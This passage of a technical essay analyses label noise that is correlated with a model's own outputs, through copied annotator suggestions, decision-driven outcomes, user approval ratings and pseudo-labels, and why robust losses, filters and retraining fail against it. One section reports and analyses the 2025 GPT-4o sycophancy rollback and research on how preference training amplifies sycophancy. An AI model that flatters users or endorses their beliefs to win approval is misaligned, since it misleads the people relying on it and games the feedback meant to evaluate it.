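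*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives a more favourable picture of human correction. Three groups of seven students sorted tweets by their stance on government measures. The first group worked unaided, and the second saw suggestions from a model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. Each student in the third saw suggestions from a copy of that model, which the researchers kept retraining on that student's own labels. The students rejected between 27% and 32% of suggestions. In the group with the fixed model, they changed 99 tweets from "comment" to "unrelated". Many of these were easy for a person, such as a tweet about the protective suit Naomi Campbell wore on a trip, which mentions "measures" but has nothing to do with policy.

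The acceptance rate barely moved between the first and second rounds, and Beck, Lee and colleagues conclude that the students remained critical. A steady rate does suggest that trust didn't grow, but students who copied half the suggestions from the start would also produce one. The control tweets, for which expert labels exist, allow an estimate. Unaided students labelled 71% of them correctly. Students with the fixed model reached 91%, and its suggestions were right on 97%. Solving

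0.97a + 0.71(1 − a) = 0.91

gives a = 0.77, and the same calculation for the retrained model gives 0.52. Copying paid off on these tweets because they came from the expert-labelled set used to build the suggestion model. On tweets held out from training, its accuracy was only 68%. Overall acceptance of at most 73% also caps a at 0.73 for the whole set, so the students may have copied right suggestions more readily than wrong ones, though with seven students per group the difference could be chance.

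These experiments are compatible if *a* depends on how easily a person can see the mistake. Human correction then removes the model's obvious errors and leaves the plausible ones in the labels.

### Outcomes the model helps to cause

In some applications, the label comes from a recorded event rather than a person's judgment of the input. A lender records whether a borrower repaid, or a hospital records whether a patient deteriorated. The model's output has already influenced the event, even if the clerk who enters the record never sees that output.

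Let d be the decision that follows from f(x), and let Y(d) be the outcome under that decision. The desired label is y = Y(d₀), the outcome under ordinary treatment d₀, but the recorded label is ỹ = Y(d). Suppose the lender whose punishing interest rate causes defaults has 1,000 borrowers who would all repay on ordinary terms. If the model wrongly rates 100 of them as risky and 30 of those default because of that rate, the recorded default rate is 30% among the borrowers rated risky and zero among the others. The probability that the decision makes the outcome match the model's wrong prediction, 0.3 here, plays the same role as a.

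Unlike copying, this mechanism protects only false alarms from correction. If the model rates a risky borrower as sound, the lender offers ordinary terms, the borrower defaults, and the recorded label correctly contradicts the rating. Retraining on the lender's records can therefore correct ratings that were too favorable while confirming some false alarms.

A second opinion can't supply an independent label here. Each borrower receives one set of terms, so Y(d₀) never happens for a borrower who was charged the punishing rate. If the lender refuses the loan, there is no repayment outcome at all. An operator can ignore the model for some randomly chosen cases and learn what happens to them, but this doesn't recover the missing outcomes for everyone else. For the same reason, ordinary records can't be used to estimate a, how often the decision changed the result. The records can also be out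 of date, because a loan may take years to repay and the lender may have replaced the model that set its terms by then.

### Approval by users

Users produce labels as a by-product of using a model. They accept a suggested line of code, edit a draft, or click a thumbs-up button, and the developer can count acceptance as "right" and an edit as "wrong". Users usually have nothing to compare the model's answer with. A model error becomes a label error when the user doesn't notice it, or notices it and likes the answer anyway. Users also rate only what the model produced, so a better answer it never gave receives no label. Any correction for acceptance bias must also account for these missing labels.

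The best-documented case concerns sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users or endorse their beliefs regardless of accuracy. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company produces such updates by first training the model on good responses, then applying reinforcement learning with several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory of past conversations and included fresher data.

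OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had each looked beneficial alone but together may have made the model sycophantic. The company believed they weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory worsened the sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

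User approval also influenced the decision to launch. Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the existing model. The results looked good, and so did the automated evaluations, but none of those evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

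This account is fairly strong evidence that approval can be a poor measure of quality, since users liked a model that its developer withdrew within days. The evidence that ratings caused the sycophancy is weaker. OpenAI made several changes at once and reversed them together, and it reports no training run that omitted only the ratings. Its explanation also allows for the possibility that the ratings did harm by diluting the primary reward. In that case, another added signal might have done similar damage without any bias in users' ratings. The ratings may not have been wholly new, either. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, describes them as part of how the company generally shapes its models, and attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

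A theoretical result shows how such a bias would work. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training on a reward learned from human preferences. They show that the direction of change depends on the covariance, in the starting model, between the reward and whether an answer endorses the user's belief. If the model endorses it with probability q, and endorsing and non-endorsing answers earn average rewards r₁ and r₀, that covariance is

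q(1 − q)(r₁ − r₀)

Endorsement becomes more common at the start of training if r₁ exceeds r₀, even slightly. When the user is mistaken, a preference for endorsement gives errors a higher reward. The formula also gives zero when q = 0, so ratings can only amplify a habit the model already has to some degree.

The source of that habit is less certain. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites Perez and colleagues (2023), who found sycophancy in pretrained models, before any training on human preferences. The finding did not replicate on OpenAI's base models. The same review describes a comparison of 17 language models in which alignment tuning amplified sycophancy, and another of 11 models which found that preference datasets reward it. Preference training therefore seems to amplify sycophancy, but it may not be the only source.

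Users' habits can change the labels even if the model stays the same. OpenAI observed that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it had seen much less of a year earlier. It admitted in its first post that it had not fully accounted for how interactions evolve over time when making the update, but gave no measurements. The annotation experiments found little short-term change. Early suggestions didn't affect later acceptance in the emissions task, and acceptance held steady over two rounds of tweets. Neither experiment covered months of daily use, during which people may come to check the model's outputs less. Training could also make errors harder for human raters to notice.

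### Labels taken from a model

Using a model's predictions as labels lets a developer label any amount of data at almost no cost. But no person checks those labels, so every model error becomes a label error, and a = 1.

A pseudo-label's effect on the model's prediction for its own input depends on how much of the original prediction the label keeps. Suppose a model assigns a photograph of a doctor a probability of 0.6 for "nurse" and 0.4 for "doctor". If the pseudo-label records only the more probable class, "nurse", cross-entropy training pushes that probability towards 1. This adds confidence without adding information about the photograph. If the label keeps both probabilities, the loss is already at its minimum and the example has no effect. The model can still improve on this photograph, but only through training on other examples, which changes the same parameters. Developers often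 discard pseudo-labels below some confidence threshold. This usually lowers the noise rate, but the wrong labels that remain are the model's most confident mistakes.

Labels from a different model aren't copied from the model being trained, but they aren't necessarily independent of it. OpenAI says that the responses it uses for supervised training come from "humans or existing models". The taggers tested by Berzak and colleagues show how many errors two programs can share. Turbo differed from the human reference on 4.68% of words and the Stanford tagger on 4.41%. With no shared errors, they would have differed from each other on 9.09% of words, but they differed on only 3.03%. Unless many words received two different wrong tags, about 3% of all words received the same wrong tag from both, which is roughly two-thirds of each tagger's errors. If the Stanford tagger's labels had been used to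 train Turbo, they would therefore have repeated more of Turbo's errors than the student reviewers did, even though neither program used the other's output. Both taggers were trained on the same dataset, which probably explains much of the overlap.

Language models from different companies show a similar tendency. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, while the two models scored 0.44 and 0.47 against labels from unassisted people. Human labels on a subjective task are noisy, which lowers any model's score against them, so the gap doesn't measure shared errors directly. But it does mean that agreement between two language models is weak evidence that either is right.

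### The routes compared

The estimates of a below assume the simple copying model, and they come from tasks too different to rank precisely.

| Source of the label | Dependence on the model's output | Could one get an independent label? | Which model the label follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators who correct suggestions | Partial. About 0.3–0.5 for trained students, 0.4–0.55 for individual crowdworkers, and at most 0.2 for swapped digits | Yes, from an annotator who doesn't see the suggestion | Usually an earlier one; the current one if suggestions update during annotation |
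| Outcomes of the model's decisions | Depends on how often the decision changes the outcome; ordinary records give no estimate | Not for cases the model has influenced; only for cases decided without it | An earlier one, sometimes by years |
| Approval by users | Strong, since users rate only what the model produced; no estimate of a | Often for factual accuracy, through a separate check; not for whether the user liked the answer | The deployed model that produced the answer; a reward learned from those ratings then scores the current one |
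| The model's own predictions | Complete, a = 1 | Yes, if a person labels the same input | An earlier one with a fixed teacher network; the current one if the teacher updates with its student |
| Another model's predictions | No copying, but shared errors: roughly two-thirds for two taggers trained on the same data | Yes, if a person labels the same input | Neither, though its errors may overlap with those of both |

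## Where each guarantee fails when errors follow the model

Copying can defeat methods that rely on independent errors, even when it leaves the number of wrong labels unchanged. If the labeller in the running example copies the model's answer half the time (a = 0.5) and otherwise judges alone with a 10% error rate (e = 0.1), one label in ten is wrong overall, the same as for a labeller who never sees the model's answer. But the local noise rate is 55% where the model is wrong and 5% where it is right, so wrong labels outnumber correct ones on the model's mistakes.

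### The threshold

On an input that the model gets wrong, the wrong label is in the majority when the local noise rate exceeds one half:

a + (1 − a)e > 0.5

Solving for a gives

a > (0.5 − e)/(1 − e)

which is 0.44 for e = 0.1. The threshold is 0.5 for a labeller who never slips and 0.375 for one who errs 20% of the time, because slips add to the copied errors. The adoption estimates from the annotation experiments, roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for trained students and 0.4 to 0.55 for individual crowdworkers, fall on both sides of 0.44. Since people adopt plausible errors more often than obvious ones, a project could be past the threshold for some of its model's mistakes and well short of it for others.

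Extra classes barely help. Under symmetric noise the errors scatter over all the wrong classes, but copied labels all name the same one. The model's answer overtakes the right one when

a/(1 − a) > 1 − eK/(K − 1)

For ten classes and e = 0.1 this happens at a = 0.47, when only 52% of the labels on that input are wrong.

A flexible model with unlimited data learns the most common label at each input, so after one round the new model would be perfect at a = 0.43 but would repeat every mistake of the old one at a = 0.45. The change is less abrupt in real training because a network fits similar inputs with the same parameters. If the old model's mistakes are scattered among similar inputs that it gets right, the labels on those inputs may outweigh the copied errors. This is unlikely to correct a tagger that labels most female doctors as nurses, because most of the inputs similar to its errors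 are also mislabelled.

### Majority vote

Suppose five labellers see the same suggestion and each decides separately whether to copy it. On an input the model gets wrong, each of them is wrong with probability 0.55, and the majority is wrong with probability

10 × 0.55³ × 0.45² + 5 × 0.55⁴ × 0.45 + 0.55⁵ = 0.593

The majority vote's error rate rises to 63% with eleven labellers and to 84% with 101. The proof that voting works requires each labeller to be right more than half the time. When each is wrong more than half the time, adding labellers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

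Taking the majority of five labels instead of a single label lowers the share of wrong labels over all inputs from 10% to 6.0%, because the majority is wrong only 0.1% of the time where the model is right. But about 98% of the remaining errors coincide with the model's, and five independent labellers would have lowered the total to 0.9%. Adding many more labellers pushes the total back up towards 10%.

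Voting is also impractical just below the threshold. At a = 0.4, the local noise rate is 46%, and a majority vote of five labellers is wrong 43% of the time. Getting the error rate under 1% would take about 840 labellers. If either all the labellers or none of them follow a persuasive suggestion, the majority is wrong at least 40% of the time, however many labellers there are.

### Symmetric losses

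For two classes and a symmetric loss such as MAE, noise with a rate η(x) that varies between inputs multiplies the loss at each input by 1 − 2η(x). In the example, this weight is 0.9 where the model is right and −0.1 where it is wrong. The robustness theorem applies only when every weight is positive. Where the weight is negative, minimizing the loss on the noisy labels increases the loss on the true label.

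Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, attributes the success of ordinary training under symmetric noise to the fact that such noise preserves the expected ordering of models. With independent labels and e = 0.1, a perfect model disagrees with 10% of them and the old model with 18%, so the better model looks better. With a = 0.5, the perfect model still disagrees with 10%, but the old model disagrees with only 9%:

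0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09

A developer who uses these labels to choose between the two would keep the old model, whatever loss produced the new one.

MAE can even do worse than cross-entropy. On an input where 55% of labels are wrong, cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.55, which at least reflects some uncertainty. If u is the probability the model gives the wrong class, the expected MAE is 1.1 − 0.2u, which is lowest at u = 1. Minimizing MAE therefore overrides the 45% of labels that are right, just as it would override a minority of random errors.

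*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* proves that if the chance of a flip depends only on the input and stays under one half everywhere, the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the true ones. The guarantee weakens as the highest local noise rate, η_max, approaches one half, because a model's excess error on true labels can be up to 1/(1 − 2η_max) times its excess error on noisy ones. At a = 0.4 that factor is 12.5.

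### Correction with average rates

Noise correction fails in a different way, because it can start from accurate noise rates and still move the estimate in the wrong direction. Take an input whose true class is 1 and which the model assigns to class 0. Only 45% of its labels are 1. Given the noise rates ρ₀ = P(ỹ = 1 | y = 0) and ρ₁ = P(ỹ = 0 | y = 1), correction estimates the probability of class 1 as

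(P(ỹ = 1 | x) − ρ₀)/(1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If the classes are equally common and the model errs equally often in both, the true average rates are ρ₀ = ρ₁ = 0.1, and the estimate is (0.45 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.4375. The correct answer is 1, so the correction has moved the estimate further from it. When the two rates are equal, the formula always increases the estimate's distance from one half, here by a factor of 1.25. It discounts part of the minority as random errors, even though the minority is right on this input.

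The formula is sound if it uses the noise rates at each input, and *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* derives it for rates that vary this way. Where the model has answered 0, a true 0 gets the label 1 with probability 0.05, and a true 1 gets the label 0 with probability 0.55. With these rates, the formula gives (0.45 − 0.05)/0.4 = 1, the right answer. The rates add up to 0.6, which satisfies the usual condition for instance-dependent noise, that ρ₀(x) + ρ₁(x) < 1 at every input. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) explains that this condition requires labels to stay informative at each input, not just agree with the truth on average. So the copied labels still carry information about the truth, but recovering it requires a separate noise table for each answer the model might have given.

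An average correction can still be useful if the model's errors go mostly in one direction. Suppose a fifth of patients have a disease and the model misses half of them but raises no false alarms. The model is again wrong on 10% of inputs, and 10% of labels are again wrong. But ρ₀ is now 0.05, and ρ₁ is

0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.30

For a missed patient, 45% of labels say "ill", and the corrected probability is (0.45 − 0.05)/0.65 = 0.62, so the correction gives the right answer even though most of the labels are wrong. It works here because the true class partly predicts where the model fails. Healthy patients are rarely labelled "ill", so a large minority of "ill" labels for one patient is strong evidence that the patient is ill. With the same local rates, the correction succeeds whenever the model misses more than a fifth of the patients who are ill.

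Even that requires knowing the true rates. A common shortcut is to estimate them from how often two labels for the same input agree. In the original two-class example, two labellers who both see the model's answer agree on 86.5% of inputs, compared with 82% for independent labellers. Treating the two labellers as independent gives a noise rate of 7.3% instead of 10%.

### Filters that look for disagreement

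Other methods try to find the wrong labels and remove them. Song and colleagues note that robust losses and loss correction mostly assume the noise doesn't depend on the input. Selecting trustworthy examples doesn't need that assumption, and they say it generally works under instance-dependent noise too. Its performance can still worsen considerably under such noise, they add, because correctly and wrongly labelled examples become harder to tell apart.

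Several noisy-label methods treat a label as suspect when it disagrees with the model's predictions. Neural networks learn widespread patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a randomly wrong label tends to have a high loss early in training. *Late Stopping* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2023) reports that on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, 92.7% of the 10,000 labels with the lowest loss were right and 91.5% of the 5,000 with the highest loss were wrong. Co-teaching also uses loss, but it trains two networks side by side, each choosing low-loss examples for the other. *AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) describes two further variants. Confident learning trains a model on held-out data and flags a label if that model gives it a low probability. During training, area under the margin (AUM) tracks the gap between the model's score for the given label and its highest score for any other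 class.

When labels follow the model, all these signals can make wrong labels look correct. If the model gives its wrong answer a probability of 0.9 and the right answer 0.1, a label that copies the model has a loss of log(1/0.9) = 0.11, while the right label has a loss of log(1/0.1) = 2.30. The filter keeps the wrong label because its loss is lower, and discards the right one.

Consider a strict filter that drops every label the old model disagrees with. At a = 0.5 it discards 9% of the data:

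- 4.5% of all labels are slips on inputs where the model is right, which the filter is meant to catch.
- Another 4.5% are correct labels on inputs where the model is wrong.

Among the examples the model gets wrong, filtering raises the noise rate from 55% to 100%, so the next model has no evidence against those mistakes. The filter still appears to have worked, because the noise rate across all the remaining data falls from 10% to 6.0%.

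The strict filter does the same to independent labels. At a = 0, the remaining data would have a noise rate of 1.2%, but every label left on the model's mistakes would be wrong. Without the filter, 90% of the labels on those mistakes would have been right, and ordinary training could have corrected the model. A filter built on an old model can therefore create model-correlated noise where there was none. Real filters are usually softer because they keep a fixed share of the data and their network changes as it learns. But Yuan and colleagues describe a similar loop with random noise, in which filters discard hard but correctly labelled examples because these also have large losses, and the network keeps improving on dominant patterns while neglecting rare ones.

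Their own method removes the labels that the network takes longest to predict consistently. Removing them raised the share of correct labels among the 25,000 most trusted from 82.9% to 93.6%. The method probably offers little protection against errors copied from a model, which a network may learn early because they follow a regular pattern.

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, but both co-teaching networks learn from the same copied labels. In confident learning, holding out an example stops the model from memorising its label, but the model can learn the same error from similar examples. Even a freshly trained model that reproduces the label frequencies exactly would give the wrong label a probability of 0.55, so the wrong label would have a loss of 0.60 and the right one a loss of 0.80. Goswami and colleagues also include SimiFeat, which needs no trained classifier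 and compares each label with those of the most similar inputs. It could catch an isolated copied error, but not one that the old model made across a group of similar inputs.

Flagging labels that disagree with the model is more useful if a person reviews the flagged cases before deleting any. In the example, half of them are correct labels that reveal a model error. But the reviewer would never see the wrong labels that agree with the model.

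### Model coupling

Doak, Smith and Ingram (2020) describe a version of this failure in *Self-Updating Models with Error Remediation*. In their system, a deployed model labels new data, a correction step repairs likely errors, and the model retrains on the result. The correction step estimates P(ŷ | y), the chance of each wrong label given the true class, but the errors follow P(ŷ | y, x) because the model computed its label from the input. If the correction step infers the same labels as the model, it estimates a noise rate near zero and changes nothing. Doak and colleagues call this the model coupling problem.

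Doak and colleagues tested self-updating with label correction on 1,000 satellite images with a ship and 1,000 without. They made 20% of the initial training labels wrong and fed in the remaining images as a simulated stream. To correct labels they used Rank Pruning, which estimates the noise rate of each class, removes that share of the least confident examples and reweights the rest. Self-updating with correction came closest to a model trained on all the true labels, but it did only slightly better than a model that had corrected its initial labels once and never updated. They call coupling between the label errors and the model the likely cause of this small gain, but report no test that isolates it. Correction could find the injected errors because they did not come from the model, but it may have missed the later errors, which came from the model's own labelling.

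Self-updating still raised accuracy by about 10% on the full ship dataset, even without correction, when people had labelled only 5% to 10% of the images. A model can learn from its own labels if most of them are right, even when it can't detect the wrong ones.

Doak and colleagues propose three remedies: a separate correction model, a loss that is immune to noise, and different input features for the prediction and correction models. The noise-immune loss is the least promising because, with self-generated labels, a = 1, so every label on the model's mistakes is wrong, and no symmetric loss is robust to that. The other two remedies depend on the correction model making different errors from the prediction model.

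### What an audit has to record

The usual quality check is to have experts relabel a random sample and count the errors. For 1,000 inputs in the running example, the expected counts are:

| Adoption probability | Wrong labels on the 900 inputs the model gets right | Wrong labels on the 100 inputs the model gets wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

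The total is the same in every row, and splitting the errors by true class doesn't help if the model errs equally often in both classes. The auditor can see the pattern only by cross-tabulating label errors with model errors, which requires a record of the model's answers at the time of labelling. The experts must also work without seeing those answers or the existing labels, or they may copy them too.

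The difference between the two error rates estimates a. In the middle row it is 55/100 − 45/900 = 0.5, with a margin of error of about 0.1, since the sample contains only 100 model errors. This rules out independent labelling but doesn't establish which side of the 0.44 threshold the project is on. A more accurate model would need a larger audit because it makes fewer errors.

People and models find some of the same cases hard, so a gap between the columns doesn't prove that anyone copied. For a single round of training, it matters only whether the local noise rate on the model's mistakes exceeds one half, whatever caused the gap.

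### Limits on recovery

Without such an audit, even a cleverer algorithm can't, in general, recover the truth from the noisy labels alone. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) proves this by constructing two cases in which the truth differs but the observed data are identical.

Their construction uses two possible worlds with the same three inputs. The first input is always positive and the third always negative, so both are anchor points, inputs whose true class is certain. The worlds differ only at the second input. Let ρ be an upper bound on the sum of the two flip rates at any input, and take ρ = 0.4. In one world, the second input is positive 62.5% of the time, and labellers flip a fifth of its positives. In the other, it is positive 37.5% of the time, and they flip a fifth of its negatives. In both worlds, exactly half of the second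 input's labels are positive, so no method can tell the worlds apart, however much data it has. Any method must therefore do badly in at least one of them, and the proof shows that its worst-case excess error is at least ρ/16.

For the copying example, ρ is 0.6 and the lower bound is 3.75%. Im and Grigas also show that the excess error of ordinary training is at most 3ρ plus a term that shrinks with more data. Their conclusion that ordinary training is optimal applies only to how its error grows with ρ, because the two bounds differ by a factor of 48, and at ρ = 0.6 the upper bound exceeds 100%.

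In the running example, two different situations can also produce the same labels. Suppose 55% of the labels on an input match the model's answer. The model may be wrong, with half the labellers copying it. Or the model may be right about a confusing input, with labellers who judge independently and err 45% of the time.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) uses relative signal strength to measure how much an input's noisy labels reveal about the right label. For two classes, it is the right label's lead over one half among noisy labels divided by its lead among clean labels, or zero if the wrong label is ahead. With independent labels and e = 0.1, it is 0.8 at every input. Copying at a = 0.5 raises it to 0.9 where the model is right and lowers it to zero where the model is wrong. If a share ε of inputs has no signal, then without further assumptions no method can guarantee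 an excess error below ε(K − 1)/K, which is 5% in the example. With enough data, ordinary training that ignores the noise guarantees an excess error of no more than about ε, or 10%, so a more sophisticated method could at most halve the guaranteed error.

The same theory explains why heavy noise is often harmless. In one version of CIFAR-10N, human annotators got 40.2% of the labels wrong, yet a linear classifier on features from a pretrained network, trained as if the labels were clean, reached 95.7% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a wrong label is more likely than the correct one on at most 4% of the images, though they call this a conjecture because it comes from comparing classifiers fitted to clean and noisy labels. If the estimate is right, 40% human noise leaves fewer inputs without signal than the 10% noise in the copying example.

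Recovery needs an assumption about how the errors arise, even for simpler noise. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) points out that the rates of class-conditional noise can't be determined from noisy labels without structural assumptions. If 5% of the clearest dog photographs are labelled "cat", the labellers may have made mistakes, or some of the animals may be cats. Anchor points make the rates identifiable for class-conditional noise, but recovery still fails in Im and Grigas's construction, which includes them.

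*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) shows that the problem becomes identifiable with at least 2C − 1 noisy labels per input, where C is the number of classes, so three are enough for two classes. Results of this kind usually determine the groups but not which group belongs to which class. The natural way to match them is to assume that the right label is the most common one, but that assumption fails above the threshold.

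A stronger assumption, that the model's answer is on record and that a and e are the same for every input, fits copied labels better. Labels then match the model's answer 95% of the time where it is right and 55% where it is wrong, so with enough labels per input the two cases can be told apart completely. With five labels, a three-to-two vote for the model's answer is evidence against it, because that split is much more common where the model is wrong than where it is right. The model is wrong in about 64% of these cases. Overruling the model whenever three or fewer of the five labels support it leaves 4.6% of inputs wrong, compared with 6.0% for a majority vote. But if e varies, the rule will also overrule the model on confusing inputs that it got right.

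## Why repeated retraining keeps some errors and removes others

When a mistake gets into the next training set, retraining can remove it at once, reduce it gradually over a few rounds until it is gone, or preserve it for a thousand rounds. The outcome depends mostly on how the new model turns a mixture of right and wrong labels into answers.

This example follows one region of similar inputs that share a right answer, such as photographs of female doctors that the current model tags as nurses. As before, there are two classes, with a = 0.5 and e = 0.1. Each round of retraining uses only fresh labels, although simulations of deployed classifiers have also used accumulated data and sliding windows.

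### Copying alone

Let wₜ be the probability that the model fₜ answers wrongly in this region. A share awₜ + (1 − a)e of the new labels is then wrong. Suppose the next model samples its answers in proportion to its training labels, so that if 45% of them say "nurse", it answers "nurse" 45% of the time. Then

wₜ₊₁ = awₜ + (1 − a)e

and subtracting e from both sides gives

wₜ₊₁ − e = a(wₜ − e)

Each round multiplies the gap between the model's error rate and the labeller's own by a. With a = 0.5 and a labeller whose own error rate is 0.1, a model that starts at 0.8 goes to 0.45, 0.275 and 0.19, and continues towards 0.1. There is no threshold. At a = 0.9 the gap still shrinks, but it takes about seven rounds to halve.

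The gap tends to close unless a = 1. At a = 1, the share of wrong labels changes randomly from round to round, because each round has a finite number of labels, until all the labels agree. If the share starts at 0.8, the labels end up agreeing on the wrong answer with probability 0.8.

### Always giving the most likely answer

Most classifiers output the most probable class rather than sampling, which amplifies whichever answer has the majority of labels. If 55% of the labels for a given kind of input are wrong, the retrained model gives the wrong answer every time. Labellers who see those answers produce labels that are again 55% wrong, so the error persists. If only 45% of the labels are wrong, the model gives the right answer every time, and the error disappears in a single round.

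With a limited number of labels, chance can put the right answer ahead. If the new model learns the majority label in the region, the error survives a round with the following probabilities:

| Labels in the region | One round, a = 0.5 | Ten rounds, a = 0.5 | One round, a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.5% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 18% | 21% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 99% | 0.6% |

At a = 0.5, an error lasts on average 2.5 rounds with 5 labels, about 6 rounds with 101 labels, and more than 1,000 rounds with 1,001 labels, so more data of this kind makes the error last longer. At a = 0.4, just below the one-round threshold of 0.44, more data makes the error disappear sooner.

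Many systems fall between sampling and always choosing the top answer. A language model that generates text at a low "temperature", for example, raises its probabilities to a power β > 1 and rescales them to sum to 1. If s is the share of wrong labels, a model that does this to the label shares answers wrongly with probability

s^β / (s^β + (1 − s)^β)

With a = 0.5, an error lasts only if β is at least about 24, which is almost the same as always choosing the top answer. With a = 0.8, a β of about 2 is enough. When copying is heavy, even mild amplification can make an error last, provided the model starts out wrong often enough.

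Below the threshold, good suggestions can lower the final error rate. Once a model is right in a region, a labeller who copies it 40% of the time mislabels only 6% of the inputs there, compared with 10% for one who works alone. With five labels per region, this copying rate leaves 0.34% of regions wrong in the long run, compared with 0.86% for independent labels. In regions this small, copying half the time (a = 0.5) reduces the share further, to 0.28%, because the model soon escapes its errors by chance and copying then makes them unlikely to return. Suggestions help in this way only if labellers are usually right when they judge alone. Where they are usually wrong, retraining will restore the error even if the model has escaped it.

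### How many independent labels it takes

Suppose labellers who see the model's answer supply a share s of the labels in the region, and people who never see it supply the rest. Where the model is wrong, the share of wrong labels is

0.55s + 0.1(1 − s)

This exceeds one half only if s is above 0.4/0.45, or about 89%. With enough data, then, 11% independent labels would remove the error.

For other adoption probabilities, the product sa replaces a, so the error persists if s > 0.44/a. With pseudo-labels, a = 1 and the limit on s is 44%, so people have to supply at least 56% of the labels in the region.

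When data are limited, 11% independent labels is too few, because right and wrong labels are then nearly equal in number. With 20% independent labels, the local noise rate is 46%, the same as at a = 0.4. The error then survives a round of retraining 21% of the time with 101 labels and 0.6% of the time with 1,001.

The independent labels must also cover inputs the model gets wrong. A random sample includes such inputs in proportion to their frequency, but a sample of easy cases may miss them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives some evidence that the choice of inputs matters. It trained language models on pseudo-labels with a limited number of true labels, estimated how much each wrong pseudo-label distorted the scores that drive training, and corrected those with the largest distortion. Training still collapsed under other selection strategies.

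In the region model, a correction also lasts without further independent labels, because once the model is right about a region, the labellers who see its answers mislabel only 5% of the inputs there.

### Stable points

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced a general framework for such loops, called performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it later meets. Let D(θ) be the distribution of inputs and labels that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Their formal version of retraining, repeated risk minimization, fits each model to the data its predecessor produced:

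θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it produces is the lowest that any model achieves on its own data. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), neither property implies the other in general.

When a = 0.5, retraining has two stable points in the region, a model that is always wrong there and a model that is always right. The wrong model disagrees with 45% of the labels collected while it is deployed, and the right model disagrees with 5% of the labels collected while it is deployed instead. Retraining from the wrong model can't find the right one, because the right model would disagree with 55% of the wrong model's labels. Somebody would have to deploy the right model to measure its 5% disagreement rate.

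Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. They propose directly minimising a model's loss on the data it produces, and give conditions under which this loss is convex, so that the search can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one.

Performative optimality doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Suppose a lender charges a higher interest rate to borrowers it rates risky. On ordinary terms, 90% of borrowers would repay, but at the higher rate 95% would default. Rating everyone safe would contradict 10% of the recorded outcomes, while rating everyone risky would contradict only 5%. Rating everyone risky has the lower loss because the higher rate causes most of the defaults.

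Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, retraining converges to a stable point with nearly minimal loss. Jessica's statistics blog post *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions* explains that the loss must be smooth and strongly convex, and that a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data. The sampling model behaves this way. A change in its error rate changes the share of wrong labels by *a* times as much, so every starting model converges to the same point. If labellers see only the most likely answer, a small change in the model can cause a large change in the data. When the model's probability for the wrong class moves from 0.49 to 0.51, the displayed answer switches and the share of wrong labels jumps from 5% to 55%.

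*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) restates the framework so that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its parameters. This fits copied labels better because two networks with different parameters but identical predictions would receive the same labels.

Jessica doubts that people always respond smoothly to small changes. She cites work on human-AI teams, where users may stop trusting the model and make every decision themselves if a more accurate update conflicts with what they expect. In the copying model, a would then fall sharply. This would make the labels more independent, even if the decisions got worse.

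### A limit on amplification

Taori and Hashimoto derive a limit on how far retraining a model on its own outputs can amplify a bias when people keep supplying some of the labels. They compare a statistic of the model's outputs, such as the share of images it labels "female", with the same statistic for human labels. A training method is consistently calibrated if its models reproduce the statistic of their training data to within δ on average, however those data are labeled.

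In the worst case, every model adds δ to the bias in its training data. With m human and k model labels per round, a share c = k/(m + k) of the new labels carries the accumulated bias forward. The total is therefore at most

δ(1 + c + c² + …) = δ/(1 − c) = ((m + k)/m) δ

This bound holds for any number of rounds. It is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%. The proof assumes that δ doesn't grow as the dataset grows.

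A perfect sampler has δ = 0, so feedback adds no bias on average. To show what happens without sampling, Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of health workers, two-thirds nurses and one-third doctors, with no clue to their jobs. A model that always gives the most likely answer labels them all nurses and is right 67% of the time. A model that samples its answers in those proportions preserves them but is right only 56% of the time (4/9 + 1/9), so a developer who selects for accuracy would choose the first model, which amplifies the bias.

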